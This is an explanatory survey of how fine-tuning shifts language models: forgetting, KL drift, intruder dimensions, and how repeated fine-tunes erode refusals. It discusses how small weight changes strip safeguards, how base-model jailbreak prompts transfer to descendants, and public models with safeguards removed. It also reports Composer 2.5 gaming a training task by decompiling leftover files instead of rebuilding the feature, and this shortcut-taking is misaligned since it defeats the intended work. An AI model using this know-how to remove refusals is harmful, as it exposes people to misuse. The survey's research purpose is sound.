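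Supervised fine-tuning can also leave most weights almost unchanged. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on school mathematics moved only 15 to 31 per cent of the weights in three models by more than a millionth. The share of changed weights depends so much on step size, number format and the threshold for counting a change that it is a poor predictor of how differently a model will behave.

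### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with many different settings. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the model succeeded, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting with six general benchmarks for the language models and drawer-opening tasks for the robot.

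The old scores stayed nearly level as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics runs. The difference remained when the researchers compared only the best trade-offs each method achieved, so a few badly chosen settings can't explain it.

To find out why, the researchers used a much smaller problem, on which they could train a network to completion many times. They first trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a right answer for an image of an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

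The KL divergence between the original and the tuned network on the *new* task predicted forgetting best. A simple curve through the results accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). Measures of weight change reached an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in internal activity reached 0.52 to 0.55.

The R² of 0.96 comes from the toy network. For the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates, which may be right, but 0.71 is low enough that other causes could also matter. They also say they have no mechanism to explain why a shift on the new task should disrupt old ones. Still, the measure is convenient, because nobody can test a language model on everything it used to know, but anyone fine-tuning it already has the prompts for the new task.

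The digit problem also shows why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the right ones, so it tends to keep the right answers in their original proportions. It ends with "4" at 0.8 and "8" at 0.2, and the KL divergence from the original, averaged over the new answers, is ln 2, or 0.69. If the network is instead fine-tuned on examples that label every even image "8", the probability of "8" rises to 1. That is equally correct, but the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. If the original network had given "8" a probability of only 0.001, the divergence would be 6.91. The divergence from supervised fine-tuning has no upper limit, because the person who writes the examples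 can choose answers that the original model would almost never give.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution nearest the original model. The proof assumes that the network can represent any mixture of two models it can represent, which isn't generally true of neural networks. It also uses the KL divergence in the same order as the example above, whereas the best predictor of forgetting averages over the original model's answers. This difference hardly matters in the toy problem, where both orders predicted forgetting well.

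Two more experiments suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar at a larger scale. Training on worked solutions from Qwen3 32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma 3 12B than in the 14-billion-weight Qwen3, whose own style was presumably closer to theirs.

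### Later tests of the KL rule

Some of the 2026 results don't fit the rule. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised one, even though its outputs had moved further in KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used another measure of output drift in a small experiment and found that two models had drifted by almost the same amount, but one retained 83 per cent of its earlier performance and the other 95 per cent.

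*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect exceptions. Staying close to the original model on the new task's prompts can protect an old task only if the two tasks' prompts are similar enough. Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks didn't test refusals, so their result is weak evidence about safeguards.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenge the idea that learning from its own answers prevents a model from forgetting. They point out that comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning change several things at once. They trained a small Llama model to imitate a larger one token by token, on text written by either the small model or the large one, and kept everything else the same. At the smaller of two step sizes, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at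 most 1.3 points. At a step size five times larger, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Which model had written the text made much less difference. The step size also determined how sparse the weight changes were, with 85 to 90 per cent of weights nearly unchanged at the smaller step size and 52 to 60 per cent at the larger one.

This result doesn't overturn RL's Razor. Neither version of the experiment used a reward, and both pulled the small model towards the same teacher, so it makes sense that they ended up in similar places. Ordinary supervised examples, by contrast, can come from any source. But reinforcement learning tends to become unstable unless the steps are small, so some of its reputation for preserving old abilities may come from the small steps.

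In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found the same effect of step size in supervised fine-tuning. They trained four models of about a billion weights until the models had learned the new data equally well, and those trained with larger steps had forgotten more. Doubling a step roughly doubles the drift in the model's internal activity but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, so larger steps cause more drift for the same improvement. Anyone who wants to specialise a model without damaging it should probably try smaller steps first, because this adds little expense and needs no extra data.

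### A fast start and a long plateau

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) devised a way to compare models using only their replies. They give each model 600 prompts, use another model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compress the lists into one short vector, the model's "DNA". The distance between two vectors shows roughly how differently the two models respond.

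Llama 3 8B was fully fine-tuned on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mathematics problems. Its distance from the original was 0.69 after 10 problems and 0.80 after 10,000. A thousand times as much data increased the distance by only 16 per cent, and most of the pattern in the vector remained recognisable throughout.

The most likely explanation is that the first few examples changed something general that affected answers to almost any prompt, such as the format or length of replies, while later examples mostly taught the model more mathematics, which made little difference to its replies to the 600 prompts. That would fit the earlier evidence that models pick up habits from very few examples. It would also make the size of a dataset a bad guide to how much the model has changed, since training on ten examples may cause most of the shift that ten thousand would.

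The scale has no natural unit, so 0.69 doesn't by itself mean the model moved far. The scale probably also has a ceiling. Once the tuned model's replies differ thoroughly from the original's, more training can't make them look much more different, so the curve would flatten even if the model kept changing. The result also comes from one model and one kind of data. But Rofin and colleagues found a similar curve when they measured the angle between the original and tuned models' internal activity. The angle rose rapidly over the first steps and slowly after that.

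A plateau on one dataset helps to explain why descendants usually remain recognisable after one round of fine-tuning, though it doesn't limit how far further training on other data can move a model. A simple classifier using the vectors could tell documented relatives from random pairs of models with about 92 per cent accuracy.

### Heavily pretrained models are easier to disturb

The same fine-tuning can do more damage to a model that has had more pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the later versions were better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3 per cent lower on a test of instruction following, and about 2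 per cent lower on a set of science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. On several tests it did no better than a version with half as much pretraining.

In much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, the researchers added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had been pretrained. At first the benefit of extra pretraining outweighs this growing sensitivity, but past some point it no longer does, and more pretraining makes the altered model worse.

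No such reversal appeared in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only mildly reassuring, because OLMo-7B had by then been trained on about 430 tokens per weight, while the reversal in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900. Nobody has shown that this ratio determines when the reversal begins, but the OLMo-7B test may have stopped too early to detect one.

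Rofin and colleagues suspect that the way pretraining ends, more than its length, makes models prone to forgetting. Developers normally shrink the step size as a run finishes, which lets the weights settle where the loss curves more sharply. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model whose step size stayed constant for most of its training, sensitivity to noise was flat until the step size began to fall, then rose sharply, as did forgetting after fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and it can't be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues shrank the step size to zero in every run of their smallest models, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

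Developers can reduce the problem before release. Watts and colleagues used a method that, at each step, finds nearby weights with a higher loss and computes the gradient there, which steers training towards flatter regions. This roughly doubles the computation per step, so in a larger test they used it only for a late stage of 50 billion tokens, on a one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The method reduced forgetting after mathematics fine-tuning by 31 per cent and the damage from rounding the weights to four bits by 40 per cent.

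None of these experiments measured refusals, but Ji and colleagues found in their work on elasticity that models with more pretraining lost trained behaviour faster, including safe answers. Flatter pretraining might not slow this loss, because it protects what the model learned from ordinary text, and models mostly learn to refuse later. It could even help someone who wants to remove refusals, since the model would keep more of its other abilities.

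## Why repeated fine-tuning can carry a model far from its base

One round of fine-tuning typically changes a model's weights by less than one per cent. But people often download a fine-tuned model, train it again and publish the result for others to train. After several rounds the model may be far from its base or still close to it, depending mainly on whether the rounds move its weights in the same direction.

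### Each round starts from the last

Suppose one company trains an open-weight model to write code and publishes the result. A second company trains that model on its own software, and a third trains the second company's model to operate a web browser. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the current weights and the new examples, so it includes no penalty for moving the weights further from the original model.

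Developers limit how far a single round of fine-tuning moves a model by taking small steps, stopping training early or, in reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty. But they normally measure that movement from the model they started with. When a third company fine-tunes a second company's model, the drift from earlier rounds doesn't count towards its limit.

The exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows how much this matters. Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(*r*/β), then rescales. If the next round takes the result as its reference, it multiplies those probabilities again. After *n* rounds, the probability of a reply *y* is

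$$\pi_n(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{(r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_n)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original model, *r*₁ to *r_n* are the rewards that the reply earns in each round, and ∝ means "in proportion to". If every round uses the same reward, the exponent is *nr*/β, which is what a single round would give with a penalty *n* times weaker.

In the earlier example, a model answers yes or no with equal probability and earns a reward of 1 for yes. One round of fine-tuning with β = 1 raises the probability of yes to 0.73. Ten such rounds, each using the model from the previous round as its reference, raise it above 0.9999, as would one round with β = 0.1. If all ten rounds had used the original model as the reference, the probability would still be 0.73.

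Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and successive rounds usually reward different things. Even so, a strict limit on each round clearly doesn't limit the whole chain.

### How small moves add up

Suppose each round moves the weights by the same distance, 1. The total distance after *n* rounds depends on how well the directions agree:

$$\text{distance}^2 = n + n(n-1)\,c$$

Here *c* is the average cosine of the angle between two rounds' changes. The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Nine perpendicular changes of length 1 give a distance of √9, or 3, while nine in the same direction give 9.

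Slight agreement in direction between rounds matters more as the chain grows. With *c* = 0.1, nine rounds give a distance of 4.0, compared with 3 for perpendicular moves, and a hundred rounds give 33, compared with 10. If *c* is negative, the rounds partly undo one another, and a second round that exactly reversed the first would return the model to its base.

In a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a reasonable first guess is that rounds of fine-tuning on unrelated subjects change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. *Sparsity Curse* found nearly perpendicular changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning, though both started from the same model and neither was descended from the other. But rounds on different subjects may still share side effects. Most fine-tuning data contains no refusals, for instance,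 so many rounds could push the same way along the few directions that control refusal, even if their other changes differ.

Small changes in output don't limit the total either. Take a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a variance of 1, and shift its centre by *d*. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

Shifting the centre of a Gaussian with unit variance by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 from the original. Ten such shifts in the same direction move the centre by 1 and give a divergence of 0.5, which is a hundred times that of one shift and ten times the sum of the ten shifts' separate divergences. If each shift were in a different dimension, the total divergence would be only 0.05. A language model's outputs aren't Gaussian, but for small weight changes their KL divergence also grows with the square of the distance the weights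 move.

Refusal rates can hide this accumulation at first. Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability σ(*z*), where *z* starts at 4.6 and each round of fine-tuning lowers it by 1. Over five rounds, the refusal rate falls from 99 per cent to 97, 93, 83, 65 and 40 per cent. The first round lowers it by about 2 percentage points and the fifth by about 24, although *z* changes equally in both. A tester who compared each model only with its parent would probably pass the first two, even though those rounds made the later, larger drops more likely.

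### Intruder dimensions over several rounds

The most detailed experiment on repeated rounds compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues, who discovered intruder dimensions in 2024, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, on six tasks in turn, including judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting duplicate questions and checking facts. With LoRA, they merged the correction into the weights after each task and trained a new correction for the next.

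LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued on later tasks, the LoRA models lost their earlier abilities much faster than the fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks lost them fastest. After a single round of fine-tuning, by contrast, LoRA usually causes less forgetting. Before each test, the researchers retrained the final layer, which turns the network's activity into an answer. The losses therefore reflect damage to the rest of the network.

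The LoRA models also gained intruder dimensions with every task, while the fully fine-tuned models kept most of their original structure. An intruder dimension is one of the strongest directions in the fine-tuned weight matrix that has a low cosine with every direction in the original matrix. For example, a new direction spread evenly over 100 of the original ones has a cosine of only 0.1 with each.

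Intruder dimensions appear to cause forgetting as well as accompany it. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. Weakening a neighbouring original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. They tested only models with a single round of fine-tuning, so the link between accumulated intruders and faster forgetting in the six-task chain is inferred, though well supported.

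LoRA creates intruders because it concentrates its change in a few directions. Suppose a new direction joins the strongest ones in a layer only if its strength exceeds 5. A LoRA correction with a single direction of strength 10 would qualify. Full fine-tuning could make a change of the same overall size with 100 directions of strength 1, since √(100 × 1²) is also 10, but none of those directions would qualify.

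Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how to calculate such a threshold for each layer from the original weights alone. Dividing it by the strength of the correction's strongest direction gives the factor by which someone would have to multiply the correction to produce an intruder:

$$s^* = \frac{\text{threshold from the original weights}}{\text{strength of the correction's strongest direction}}$$

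With a threshold of 5 and a correction of strength 2, *s*\* is 2.5. The correction is safe on its own, but two more rounds of the same change would raise its strength to 6 and create an intruder.

In tests on 18 corrections to models from seven families, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value in 82 per cent of cases, but using the typical measured value for every layer did equally well. The formula's advantages are that it does not require measuring the trained correction at many strengths and that it can usually predict which layers will have intruders.

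Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91 per cent of Mistral 7B's layers after rank-256 training on mathematics or instructions, compared with 8 to 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and none for OLMo 2 7B. Repeatedly applying LoRA may therefore cause problems much sooner in Mistral than in OLMo.

Xie and Alanwar also multiplied whole corrections by a constant, which shows what would happen if several rounds made exactly the same change. They measured the damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among. For Llama 3.1 8B with a rank-256 mathematics correction, perplexity was 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times normal strength, when the model could no longer predict ordinary English. OLMo 2 with a rank-16 correction reached only 7.5 at four times normal strength.

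A real second round wouldn't repeat the first exactly, because the model would already have learned much of what the examples teach. These figures are therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast, but they do show that forgetting can stay mild for a while and then become catastrophic.

*VeFA* (2025) counted intruders in a larger version of RoBERTa after LoRA training on six tasks. The three tasks that started from a model already fine-tuned to compare sentences ended with more intruders than the other three. The paper considers the earlier fine-tuning the likely reason, but the tasks also differed, so this is weak evidence that repeated fine-tuning adds intruders.

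### Refusals after several rounds

Very few studies measure safety over successive rounds of fine-tuning. In the most direct, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B three rounds of LoRA training, one each on completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each round used 5,000 harmless examples, and they merged its LoRA update into the model before starting the next. They tried the tasks in all six orders, then sent the models 240 harmful requests.

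Both models complied with more harmful requests after the three rounds than before. Much of the difference between orders depended on which task came last. All six orders contain the same three tasks, so the order wouldn't matter if each task added a fixed amount of damage. A later round can evidently offset some of the harm from an earlier one, or add to it.

This agrees with an earlier result that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite. Ung and colleagues gave models one round of safety training and one round of training on another task, and found that safety suffered more when the other task came second. The latest round seems to affect refusals disproportionately, which is a problem for a developer whose safety training comes first in every chain.

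The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from repetition. Three rounds also involve three times as much training as one, and the researchers didn't run a single round on the combined data for comparison. They did train both models on three successive batches of code, but each batch had only about 1,667 examples, which they considered too few for a fair comparison. The other available multi-round result is from Bach and colleagues' four-task run, described earlier, in which 16.6 per cent of the final model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Nobody has measured refusals over the ten or twenty rounds at which the arithmetic would become alarming.

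### GLM-5.3 and Composer 2

Commercial developers have changed models much more than these experiments did. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on known software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. On a related set of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105, up from 29 for GLM-5.2.

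The extra training specialised the model as well as improving it, since some scores rose much more than others. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of long tasks on the command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3 per cent. The score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known software flaws, rose from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent, and the score on a set of difficult academic questions rose from 54.7 to 62.5 per cent.

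Zhipu intended part of this result. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had the model practise cyber tasks to improve at finding vulnerabilities. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the gains in building attacks went beyond what Zhipu intended. The model card describes this ability as "emergent", which seems a little overstated because the model had practised a closely related skill.

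According to the model card, the two models have "the same base model". This could mean that Zhipu continued from the finished GLM-5.2 or that it returned to the pretrained model behind both. DeepLearning.AI describes the work as fine-tuning GLM-5.2. In either case, the scores show a large change in ability but don't measure how far the weights moved.

The starting point is clearer for Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued pretraining on mostly code, added a short supervised stage, and then ran reinforcement learning on all the weights. The score on CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own engineers, rose from 36.0 to 61.3 per cent.

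Only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's own share was 85 per cent, according to the company's *Composer* page. If both figures count the base model's computation the same way, Cursor's additional training grew from about three times the base model's computation to nearly six times.

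These are the company's own figures, and Robinson gave his after users had noticed references to Kimi, which the launch announcement had not mentioned. Cursor therefore had a reason to emphasise its own contribution. The claim is still plausible, because reinforcement learning on long coding tasks takes a lot of computation.

However, the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how far a model has moved from its base. Much of it goes into generating attempts, and the model may learn very little from each one. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of repairing software, Composer 2 scored 73.7 per cent, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's own test, so the software around the model explains part of the apparent gain. Composer 2 improved most on Cursor's own benchmark, which is the one most like its training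 tasks.

Small changes at each training step can add up to a large change over many steps, as with the ten small shifts of the Gaussian. According to the report, Cursor sent the changes in the weights to other computers after each step, and these compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". A full copy of the model, with 1.04 trillion weights, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. The smaller figure covers only a single step, so it puts no limit on how far the model can drift in total.

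Cursor also uses reinforcement learning on live interactions with users, and releases updated versions of Composer several times a day. Over a month, that would be dozens of rounds of training. Comparing each version only with the one before would be a very weak check for drift over the whole series, because each change is likely to look small.

Training can also teach behaviour that nobody wanted. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case the model decompiled leftover Java files to recover what was missing instead of working it out. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools. A company that later fine-tuned such a model would inherit any that the monitoring had missed, and might take them for the base model's normal behaviour.

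### Why descendants usually remain recognisable

A model's ancestry can normally still be traced after many rounds of fine-tuning. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, built families of models over four generations and devised a similarity score for checking whether one model came from another. They use the difference between the two models' weights to build a third network, give all three the same test inputs, and check whether the responses fit together as they should for a parent and child.

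For ResNet-18, an image classifier, a model's similarity score was usually 0.83 to 0.88 with its parent, 0.54 to 0.57 with its grandparent, and 0.39 to 0.45 with its great-grandparent. Unrelated models scored between 0 and 0.2. Similarity fell with each round of fine-tuning, but even the great-grandchildren were easy to distinguish from unrelated models.

The steepness of the decline is hard to interpret. Shang and colleagues trained the score to be high for parents and their children and low for other pairs, which probably exaggerates the drop between parent and grandparent. The figures also come from image classifiers trained on sets of photographs of subjects such as dogs or flowers, and language models may not lose similarity to their ancestors at the same rate. The team did find the same general pattern in families of another image classifier, an image generator and Llama 3.

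*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer which language models were fine-tuned from which. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probability it gives them, and its descendants largely keep this increase. If one model shows traces of two tasks and another shows traces of the same two plus a third, the second was probably fine-tuned from the first.

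The researchers built 25 family trees from three base models and seven tasks, then tried to reconstruct them from these probabilities alone. They identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing in a tree of seven models. The task was much easier because they knew the original model, had every model in the tree and could test with the actual training examples. But the method wouldn't have worked if each round of fine-tuning had completely erased the effects of earlier rounds.

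This is unsurprising given how small the weight changes are. The largest relative change in the single rounds of supervised fine-tuning described earlier was 0.0094. Nine rounds of that size would give a total change of about 0.028 if the changes were in unrelated directions, and 0.085 if they were all in the same direction. Even in the second case, the weights would be much closer to the original's than to those of any model trained from scratch.

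A fine-tuned model can be easy to trace to its base from its weights but behave quite differently, since a small change in a sensitive direction is enough to remove its refusals. A model that has lost its base's safeguards can still inherit the base's weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that prompts designed to mislead a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models.

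### Keeping a chain close to its base

The most reliable way to avoid accumulating drift over many rounds of fine-tuning is to start each round from the original base model. Cursor did this with Composer 2.5, which it trained from the same copy of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2 instead of continuing from Composer 2. The new model's drift then depends only on its own training. But restarting means paying to teach the old skills again, and it requires the old training data. Someone who downloads another person's fine-tuned model usually has only the weights, not that data.

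LoRA can apply the same idea with fewer resources. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging successive adapters into the weights. Every adapter then starts from the original model, and intruder dimensions from different tasks don't build up in the same matrix. The drawback is that a model with the coding adapter loaded doesn't have the skills in the browser adapter.

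Where a chain is unavoidable, the developer can keep the original as a fixed reference. In the yes-or-no example, this held the probability at 0.73 however many rounds followed. But the exact solution also reveals a problem. If the tenth round starts from the ninth model but penalises distance from the original, its ideal result is

$$\pi_{10}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r_{10}/\beta}$$

The rewards from the first nine rounds have disappeared. Fully optimised training would remove the earlier specialisation along with the unwanted drift wherever the penalty applies. A developer would therefore want to apply the penalty only to requests where the original model's behaviour is worth keeping, such as harmful requests.

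Replay can do this. In each of their three rounds of fine-tuning, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed in 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that sounded harmful. One version used DER, the method described earlier that penalises changes in the model's scores for stored requests. Standard DER records those scores when a request is stored, which in a long chain could be after several rounds of drift. Their version instead took all the scores from the original model before the first round.

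In another version, the model simply trained on the supplied refusals and helpful answers. The table shows the change from the original Mistral 7B in percentage points, averaged over three of the task orders.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original model's scores | −5.4 | +5.1 |
| Training on supplied answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |

Matching the original's scores kept the model close to where it began, as intended. However, the original Mistral was not very safe. It must have answered more than half of the harmful requests for a fall of 51.1 points to be possible, so a model that stays close to it keeps much of that compliance. Training on supplied answers made the model far safer but also made it refuse many more harmless requests. The two methods differed in the same way on Llama 3 8B.

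Drift along a chain can thus be desirable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the internal direction that controls refusal. Training on supplied answers produced the lower rate of harmful replies, even though it turned this direction further from the original's. Measuring how closely a descendant's refusal direction matches the original's therefore cannot replace testing whether the descendant refuses.

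Weight averaging moves the whole model back towards its base. Suppose each round of fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 1 in the same direction, and the developer then averages the new weights equally with the original ones. The distance from the original is 0.5 after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never reaches 1. Without averaging, the distance after nine rounds would be 9.

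The same arithmetic weakens everything the model has learned in fine-tuning. Each averaging halves the changes from every round so far, so after nine rounds only 1/512 of the first round's change remains. A developer could give the original less weight, but then the model would drift further. In the single-round test by Alssum and colleagues, merging the tuned model with the original removed most of the damage that mathematics training had done to refusals, but left more of it than the replay methods did.

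More selective methods restrict only the changes most likely to do harm. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* protects the strongest directions in each weight matrix by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum \lVert U_k^{\top}(W - W_0)\,V_k \rVert^2$$

The columns of *U_k* and *V_k* are the *k* strongest output and input directions of the original matrix *W*₀, and the sum runs over the protected matrices. The penalty applies only to changes between those directions, so the rest of the matrix can change freely. Setting *k* = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, while at the maximum *k* the penalty applies to every change. The paper's main tests used *k* = 768.

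After mathematics training, Qwen2.5 7B's average on six unrelated tests fell from 54.1 to 53.4 per cent with this method, and to 52.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also produced a higher mathematics average, 39.2 compared with 37.8, and took only 6 per cent more GPU time. But it barely helped on the safety test, where Qwen's score fell from 73.0 to 70.5 with the method and to 70.3 without it. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score rose slightly with the method and fell slightly without it.

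Xie and Alanwar took a similar approach to LoRA, using their thresholds to limit the strength of the correction in each layer. This reduced forgetting by 62 per cent in the most fragile model they tested, without lowering its performance on the new task.

Neither method has yet been tested over a long chain of fine-tuning rounds. For either to work there, the developer would have to calculate the protected directions or thresholds once, from the original model, and use them in every round. If the developer recalculated them from the latest model before each round, the reference point would move again, and the method could end up protecting new directions introduced in earlier rounds.

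### When to expect a large divergence

A chain of fine-tunes is most likely to end far from its base when successive rounds reward the same kind of behaviour, train heavily and merge each result into the weights. A company that keeps improving one coding model for years is a good example. Its rounds share a goal, so their effects should mostly add up, and the company has little reason to preserve abilities its customers don't use.

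Light rounds of fine-tuning on unrelated subjects should move a model away from its base much more slowly. Ten unrelated rounds of reinforcement learning that each change the weights by 0.0014, the figure measured earlier for two Qwen models, would give a total relative change of about 0.0044. That is less than half of what a single heavy round of supervised fine-tuning can cause. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved, and a model fine-tuned ten times may be closer to its base than another fine-tuned once.

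Refusals are the main exception to this reassuring arithmetic. They can disappear after a very small change, and most later training does nothing to preserve them. Checking whether a descendant still refuses what its base model refused requires running the same tests on both, because neither the distance between their weights nor a comparison with the descendant's immediate parent will reliably show the difference.

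## Modified models in circulation and the rules for them

Comparing a modified model with its base requires knowing which model the base was. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that information comes mainly from labels that uploaders attach to their models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these labels in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site.

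### Family trees on Hugging Face

Each model on the site has a short machine-readable record that can list its licence, languages, task and, if the uploader has named one, its parent model. A child model may be a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a quantised copy. Laufer and colleagues collected all the records and linked each model to its stated parent.

The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 models. IBM's original has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants, and these extend the tree to five generations.

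Most trees are wide and shallow, because people usually start from a well-known release rather than a stranger's version of it. Of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent in the paper's count, 40,922 (21 per cent) had a parent that was itself a recorded fine-tune, and for 10,965 (6 per cent) the grandparent was one too.

A few chains are far longer, with some models nearly 40 generations from the root of their tree. That figure appears to include quantised copies, adapters and merges, so it doesn't mean 40 rounds of training. Even so, some public models may have been through many more rounds than the three or four in the refusal experiments described earlier.

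Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar the records of related models were. They turned each record into a list of terms, weighted rare terms more heavily than common ones, and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. Models from the same family had more similar records than randomly paired models. Less predictably, two fine-tunes of the same parent were more similar to each other than either was to the parent.

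Random changes would leave sibling models more like their parent than like each other. Suppose a record has ten traits and each child changes two at random. Each child still shares eight traits with the parent, but two children share only about 6.4 with each other, because they have usually changed different ones. If all the children change the same two traits in the same way, they share all ten with one another and only eight with the parent. The records on Hugging Face look more like this second case, so fine-tuners must tend to make the same changes.

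One common change is to the licence, which differed between parent and child in 15 per cent of 320,065 pairs of models. Laufer and colleagues found they could order the twenty most common licences so that 84 per cent of the changes were to a licence later in the order. Restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and several of Meta's Llama models, mostly came early in the order, and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 came later.

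Some of these changes may break the original terms. The Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the agreement, while Apache 2.0 contains no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that people's preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, though the same pattern would appear if they had never read the licence. Either way, someone who downloads a later descendant may never learn that the original developer prohibited their intended use.

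Fine-tunes also tend to list only one or a few languages, most often English, whereas base models with many descendants tend to list many. A parent model's card, the page that describes the model and its limits, is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

These findings rest on what uploaders wrote about their models, as the study didn't examine weights or behaviour. A fine-tune labelled as English-only may still work well in French, and a model whose record matches its parent's may have lost all of the parent's refusals. The trees also omit any parent that the uploader didn't name, just as Cursor didn't name Kimi when it announced Composer 2. Checking the labels would require methods that infer ancestry from weights or outputs.

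### Models with safeguards removed

Some uploaders advertise that their models no longer refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That would be about one for every 290 models in the 2025 study, and probably a smaller share of the models on the site in July 2026.

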